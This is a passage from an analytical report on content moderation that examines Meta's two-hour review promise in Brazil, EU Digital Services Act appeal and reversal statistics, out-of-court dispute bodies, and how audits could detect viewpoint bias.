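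Secrecy about algorithms can be reasonable, because a full description would help people who run bots. But publishing the number of wrongful restrictions for each campaign, and the time Meta took to lift them, would give those people almost no help. *UN Presses Meta Over Manipulation in Brazil’s Election* (Chade, 2026) reports that on October 21, UN human rights experts asked Meta to assess whether its systems had disproportionately restricted one side. The experts asked the right question, but Meta would be assessing itself, so its answer would carry more weight if it gave independent researchers the underlying records.

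### Whether two hours is fast enough

Meta's promise in Brazil covered only the advertising accounts of the presidential campaigns. The table compares the autumn's cases with it.

| Case | How long it lasted | Covered by the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Lula's advertising | About an hour, by Meta's account | Yes |
| Revelando Brasil | Morning to mid-afternoon | No |
| No Kings | About 90 minutes hidden, 4 hours until full access | No |
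| Latinos Con Angie | Over an hour, back by the next morning | No |

Even if the promise had covered everyone, Meta could have kept it while Lula's advertising was off for an hour and the No Kings account was hidden for 90 minutes, because it requires only that a person evaluate a restriction within two hours. The No Kings organizers were still locked out more than two hours after the public could see their posts again, so a useful limit would cover the time until the account fully works.

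For advertising, two hours is probably fast enough on most days. A campaign that advertises around the clock for the last two weeks would lose about 0.6 percent of its 336 hours, and it could spend the unused money later, except at the very end. A live event can't be moved. If a protest matters online for five hours, a two-hour suspension takes away 40 percent of that time.

For live events, Meta should review accounts before suspending them. Organizers announce national protests and rallies publicly, so Meta could identify the accounts involved in advance and give them a temporary allowance for heavy activity. Scammers would try to get the same allowance, so Meta would have to check who runs each account, which it could do in a quiet week before the event. An account that starts posting scam links could still lose the allowance immediately.

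Meta could easily find enough reviewers to keep the promise it made in Brazil, because the promise covered only the presidential campaigns and the runoff had two candidates. Extending it to everyone running for office would take more people, but perhaps not very many. If 20,000 candidates have accounts and 1 percent of them are automatically restricted each day, there would be 200 cases a day. At half an hour per case, reviewing them would take 100 hours, or about 13 people working eight-hour shifts.

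The cases would not arrive evenly, though. If 40 came in within minutes during an evening of rallies, Meta would need ten reviewers on duty to finish them in two hours, compared with about four for an average hour. Those reviewers would also need to know the country and the language, at a time when Meta is handing most review work to AI. A fast second check by software could clear the obvious mistakes, as Meta says it did for No Kings, and leave reviewers the accounts that really might be fake.

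## What European appeals data show

Ordinary users in the European Union have a legal right to challenge what a platform does to their posts and accounts, so they don't have to rely on promises like the one Meta made to Brazil's presidential campaigns. The Digital Services Act, which took full effect in February 2024, requires platforms to explain their decisions, reconsider them on request and publish the results. Those results cover tens of millions of appeals, far more than the complaints campaigners have collected, but they are easy to misread.

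### The steps of an appeal

The Act covers online platforms of every size, with stricter rules for the biggest (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The stricter rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Before any appeal, Article 17 requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons", as quoted in ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), and to send a copy to a public database. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Earlier studies they cite found that platforms mostly pointed to their terms of service without naming the rule, which gives a user little to argue against.

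Under Article 20, users can then complain to the platform itself, free of charge, if it removed their post or rejected their report. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and forbids platforms to make them solely by automated means. Meta's software rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa video without human review, which this rule would not allow. But the rule sets no minimum amount of human work, so a reviewer who accepts the software's suggestion after a few seconds may satisfy it.

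The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's process for letting users challenge decisions does not comply with the Digital Services Act (Slaughter and May, *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA*). Fines can reach 6 percent of global revenue (RPC, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA*, 2026).

Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the rest. Nine such bodies operate in eight countries. Platforms must deal with these bodies "in good faith" but do not have to follow their rulings. Users can still go to court.

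### How often platforms reverse themselves

Since the Act began to apply, users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms have reversed 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

More detailed figures exist for the second half of 2025, the first period for which platforms had to use a common template. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports of the largest services and found 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of them, or 39.1 percent. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report the outcomes.

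Google Shopping reversed its decision in 90.3 percent of 2.3 million complaints, and the clothing retailer SHEIN did so in 93.5 percent of about 500,000. These complaints presumably concern product listings rather than speech. Across TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, the reversal rate was about 35 percent.

Spread over 184 days, 45.3 million complaints come to about 246,000 a day. If each reviewer decided 200 to 400 a day, 600 to 1,250 reviewers working each day could handle every complaint in the EU. Long videos would require more reviewers, but a platform can't plausibly argue that human review of European appeals is impossible.

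The same reports include each company's estimate of the precision of its automated moderation. Trujillo and colleagues collected these estimates, and the table shows them beside the reversal rates.

| Platform | Complaints decided | Reversed | Precision the platform reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% | 97.6% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | about 36% | 96% and 97% |
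| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% | 86%, excluding ads |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 11.8% | 94% |

TikTok had the highest reversal rate, which would suggest it made the most mistakes, but it also had the highest precision. YouTube had the lowest of both. One reason may be that the two companies receive different kinds of appeals. YouTube recorded 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints, far more than any other platform, and large numbers of unfounded appeals lower the reversal rate regardless of how accurate the original decisions were.

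TikTok's two figures are also hard to reconcile. It reported 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative, and its reversals come to about 7.1 million, equal to 2.8 percent of that number. Its precision figure implies that only 2.4 percent of automated actions were wrong, too few to produce that many reversals even if every wronged user had appealed. Some of the successful complaints must have come from people whose reports TikTok had rejected, and others may have concerned decisions by human moderators. The staff who hear appeals may also be more lenient than those who check the precision samples.

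YouTube's report gave its software a recall of 0.0015 for ordinary videos, which would mean it caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. That is implausible for a company that removes millions of videos, so YouTube was probably measuring something else. YouTube also reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but the public database contains only 170,000 of them. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports, yet marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues advise caution in using any of these data to compare platforms.

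### What a reversal rate measures

A reversal rate is the share of contested decisions that a platform or an outside body overturns. To turn it into an error rate for all decisions, we would have to know how often the uncontested ones were wrong.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users contest 1 percent of the removals, and the platform reverses half of those, admitting 5,000 mistakes. The error rate is 0.5 percent if the 990,000 uncontested removals were all correct and 99.5 percent if they were all wrong. The reversal rate is 50 percent either way. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't tell from the appeals alone whether the true error rate is nearer 2 percent or 30 percent.

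A small random sample gives a far better estimate of the error rate. If people checked 1,000 randomly chosen uncontested removals and found 50 mistakes, we would estimate the overall error rate at about 5.5 percent and could be fairly confident that it lay between 4 and 7 percent.

As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, people who are sure that a post was harmless are more likely to contest its removal, which raises the reversal rate above the true error rate. Other people never see the notice, don't think an appeal will work or have lost interest, so many mistakes never reach a reviewer. Spammers with thousands of accounts may appeal everything.

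A reversal on a borderline post may not mean that the first decision was a mistake. For the comment that 40 percent of raters called toxic, a second rater chosen at random would, on appeal, reverse a removal 60 percent of the time and a decision to leave it up 40 percent of the time. A high reversal rate on such posts reflects how much people disagree, and it would stay high however carefully the platform worked.

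Nor does a reversal repair whatever caused the mistake, as the 210 successful appeals over the Colombian cartoon showed.

### Rulings by outside bodies

Reviewers outside the platform have less reason to defend its decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the Dublin-based body received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible. The Centre checks whether the platform followed its own policies, and considers human rights when applying the exceptions in those policies. It began with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*.

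The Centre reviewed the post or account material in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of them. In another 7,378 cases, the platform supplied nothing to review, so the Centre decided in the user's favor by default. If defaults count as losses, the platforms lost 88 percent of all these cases. But a default decision only shows that the platform didn't send the material, and its original moderation decision may have been correct.

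Default rulings, made when information is missing, explain much of the disagreement among the published figures. The platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 show 85.5 percent of out-of-court decisions going against them, while the Commission gives 52 percent for the first half of that year. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings but in 72.1 percent of those that reached a full legal review. These figures appear in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights. Where the platform was expected to supply the restricted post, User Rights had to decide 66 percent of disputes with information missing, and it ruled for the user in nearly all of those.

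Excluding default decisions lets the platforms determine which cases count, which matters most for account suspensions. More than 5,000 eligible disputes were about suspended accounts, but Appeals Centre Europe received enough material to review fewer than 150, and it overturned about a third of those. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. If Meta could find the content more easily when the violation was clear, a third would underestimate the overturn rate for the other cases.

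In the complaints it reviewed, the Centre overturned 52 percent of removals and 63 percent of decisions to leave a reported post up. The errors it found depended heavily on the rule involved.

| Policy | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 45% (35 of 77) | 70% (1,006 of 1,433) |
| Violence and crime | 60% (12 of 20) | 75% (138 of 183) |
| Dangerous organizations | 61% (22 of 36) | 43% (9 of 21) |
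| Misinformation | 0% (0 of 12) | 31% (96 of 310) |
| Restricted goods and services | 65% (65 of 100) | 0% (0 of 19) |

Several of these groups are very small, and only the hate speech figure for posts left up is based on more than a few hundred cases. The pattern still makes sense. The rules on restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, seem to catch a lot of harmless posts. For hate speech, the Centre found far more posts that platforms had wrongly left up than posts they had wrongly removed.

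The evidence is weaker for removals than for posts left up. The Centre can open the link to a post that is still online without the platform's help, but only the platform has a copy of a post it has deleted. As a result, the Centre was able to examine about two thirds of the disputes it decided over posts left up, but only about one third of those over removals. A platform could hide wrongful removals by not replying to the Centre.

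The complainants differ too. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about posts left up came from three organizations that monitor hatred: digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. They know the rules and choose what to submit. The Centre agreed with them 68 percent of the time, and with digiQ 84 percent. Complainants won a little under 60 percent of the roughly 1,100 other cases. Most people appealing against a removal are acting for themselves and have never read the policy, so their cases will probably be weaker.

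The bodies may also have an incentive to side with users, because users choose which body to approach, platforms pay for it, and a reputation for doing so might attract more work. These figures don't show that this has happened, and a body that lost its independence could lose its certification. An easy check would be to send the same hundred files to several bodies and compare the rulings.

### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

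User Rights tracks what happens after its rulings. In about 65 percent of cases, the platform ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended, including cases where User Rights agreed with the platform's original decision. The rate was near 90 percent at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta's platforms. Eder and colleagues also report that complainants finally got the post restored or removed in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and under 7 percent at Meta.

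The gap is too wide to come from ordinary differences in the cases, though TikTok's willingness to concede early could explain part of it. Before User Rights rules, it shows the complainant's argument to the platform, which may then reverse its decision. More than a third of completed cases ended that way. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another.

TikTok doesn't always comply with rulings by Appeals Centre Europe. In March 2026, a media development charity complained to the Centre about a TikTok video of a newsreader talking about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. Somebody had used AI to replace the newsreader's voice and match the lip movements to it. The Centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April. The Centre has made about 1,000 rulings for the three monitoring groups and knows of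 only a handful that any platform has carried out. Companies may be more willing to restore a user's post than to delete one at a stranger's request.

Thomas Hughes, who runs the Centre and was the founding director of the Oversight Board, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that non-binding rulings still matter. The Act obliges the largest platforms to reduce "systemic risks", and it lists carrying out these rulings as one way to do this. A company that ignores thousands of them may therefore have to explain itself to the Commission. This is a slow remedy for the person who complained. The Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, so a campaign that loses its account in the last week before an election would get its ruling long after the vote.

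In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms recorded 14,989 out-of-court disputes, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. Because so few cases get this far, the outside rulings are most useful as a check on how platforms apply particular rules. For example, the Centre agreed with platforms' decisions to leave a post up in 427 hate speech cases and disagreed in 1,006. A platform could compare the two groups to find mistakes its reviewers or models keep making.

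### The charge that the Act is censorship

American critics say that the Act is itself a tool of censorship. Such a law could lead to more removals even if no official asks for them. In the earlier worked example, software without reviewers should remove posts that are at least 67 percent likely to break the rule. If the threat of a fine raises the cost of a missed violation from 2 to 8, that threshold falls to 33 percent, and the platform would remove many posts that probably do not break the rule.

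Responding to claims that the Digital Services Act leads to censorship, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier cited 5.6 million pieces of content that users had won back, about 35 percent of those they challenged. He called this "the opposite of censorship", according to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. The Commission could make the same argument with the 50 million total published in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*.

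The right to be given reasons and to appeal protects speech from private companies as well as from governments. But the 50 million reversals don't show whether the Act protects speech overall. Platforms already heard appeals before the Act, so they would have restored some of these posts anyway. The total also grows when platforms make more mistakes. If fear of fines had led them to delete twice as many harmless posts, the Commission would probably have announced a larger number.

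The Commission also points out that 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 were based on the platforms' own rules rather than European or national law. This is decent evidence against the idea that governments order most removals. The figure understates the law's influence, though, because platforms commonly record illegal posts as breaches of their own terms. LinkedIn and Pinterest told readers of their reports that they do this. Snapchat was the only company to mark the overlap systematically in the database, and it did so in 28.9 percent of cases. A company could also tighten its own rules to avoid trouble, and removals under the new rules would still count toward the 99 percent.

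In the cases it reviewed, Appeals Centre Europe told platforms about 1,350 times that a post should have come down and about 300 times that one should have stayed up. Critics could cite this imbalance, but the centre was applying the companies' own rules, and platforms were free to refuse its rulings and seem to have done so in most cases. A better test of the charge, which nobody has published, would compare how often a platform wrongly removed posts by Europeans and by people elsewhere who write in the same language, such as Spanish or Portuguese, before and after the Act applied.

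### What the figures can't show about viewpoint

None of these sources breaks appeals down by political side. Companies using the official template are supposed to report results by type of violation and by language, but only Facebook and Instagram reported their software's accuracy for all 24 official languages. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported it by country.

The rulings on hate speech have a political slant, though not necessarily an unfair one. The three monitoring groups mostly reported posts attacking Roma, migrants, gay and transgender people, Muslims and Jews, and in Poland their complaints included posts by prominent politicians. If platforms carried out every ruling, opponents of immigration would probably lose more posts than its supporters. That would be viewpoint suppression only if comparable abuse from the other side stayed up, or if harmless criticism of immigration came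 down with the abuse. The Centre's figures can't show whether either happens, since they depend on what people decided to report.

Even a separate reversal rate for each side would not help much. In the dam example, the software removes 6 percent of the opponents' harmless posts and 0.5 percent of the supporters'. If each side wrote 10,000 such posts, the opponents would lose 600 and the supporters 50. Suppose each side successfully appeals one in ten of these removals and also files an equal number of appeals that fail. The opponents would win 60 of 120 appeals and the supporters 5 of 10. Both sides would have a reversal rate of 50 percent, although the opponents had lost twelve times as many harmless posts.

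An audit like the one suggested earlier for the FTC could settle the matter. People from both camps would judge a random sample of posts without knowing what the platform had done with them. Because most posts stay up, the auditors would sample removed and remaining posts separately, then scale each result to the platform's totals. If each camp in the dam dispute had written a million posts, the results might look like this.

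| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of removed posts found harmless | 40% | 50% |
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of remaining posts found to break the rules | 1% | 1% |
| Share of harmless posts wrongly removed | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Share of violations missed | 24% | 49% |

Half of the removals of supporters' posts were mistakes, a larger share than for opponents, so supporters might well have the higher reversal rate. Yet opponents' harmless posts are twice as likely to be removed and supporters' violations are twice as likely to stay up, which appeals could not have revealed.

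An audit of 1,000 removed posts and 5,000 remaining ones from each side, with three people judging each post, would need 36,000 reviews. Six people doing 200 reviews a day each could finish in about six weeks. The auditors should report separately the posts on which the three reviewers disagreed, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement. They would also have to decide which posts belong to which side, and people could reasonably dispute some of those choices.

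The Act gives approved researchers a right to platform data, including internal records, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Researchers could use this right to obtain the removal logs that such an audit would need. Access has been difficult so far. The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data.
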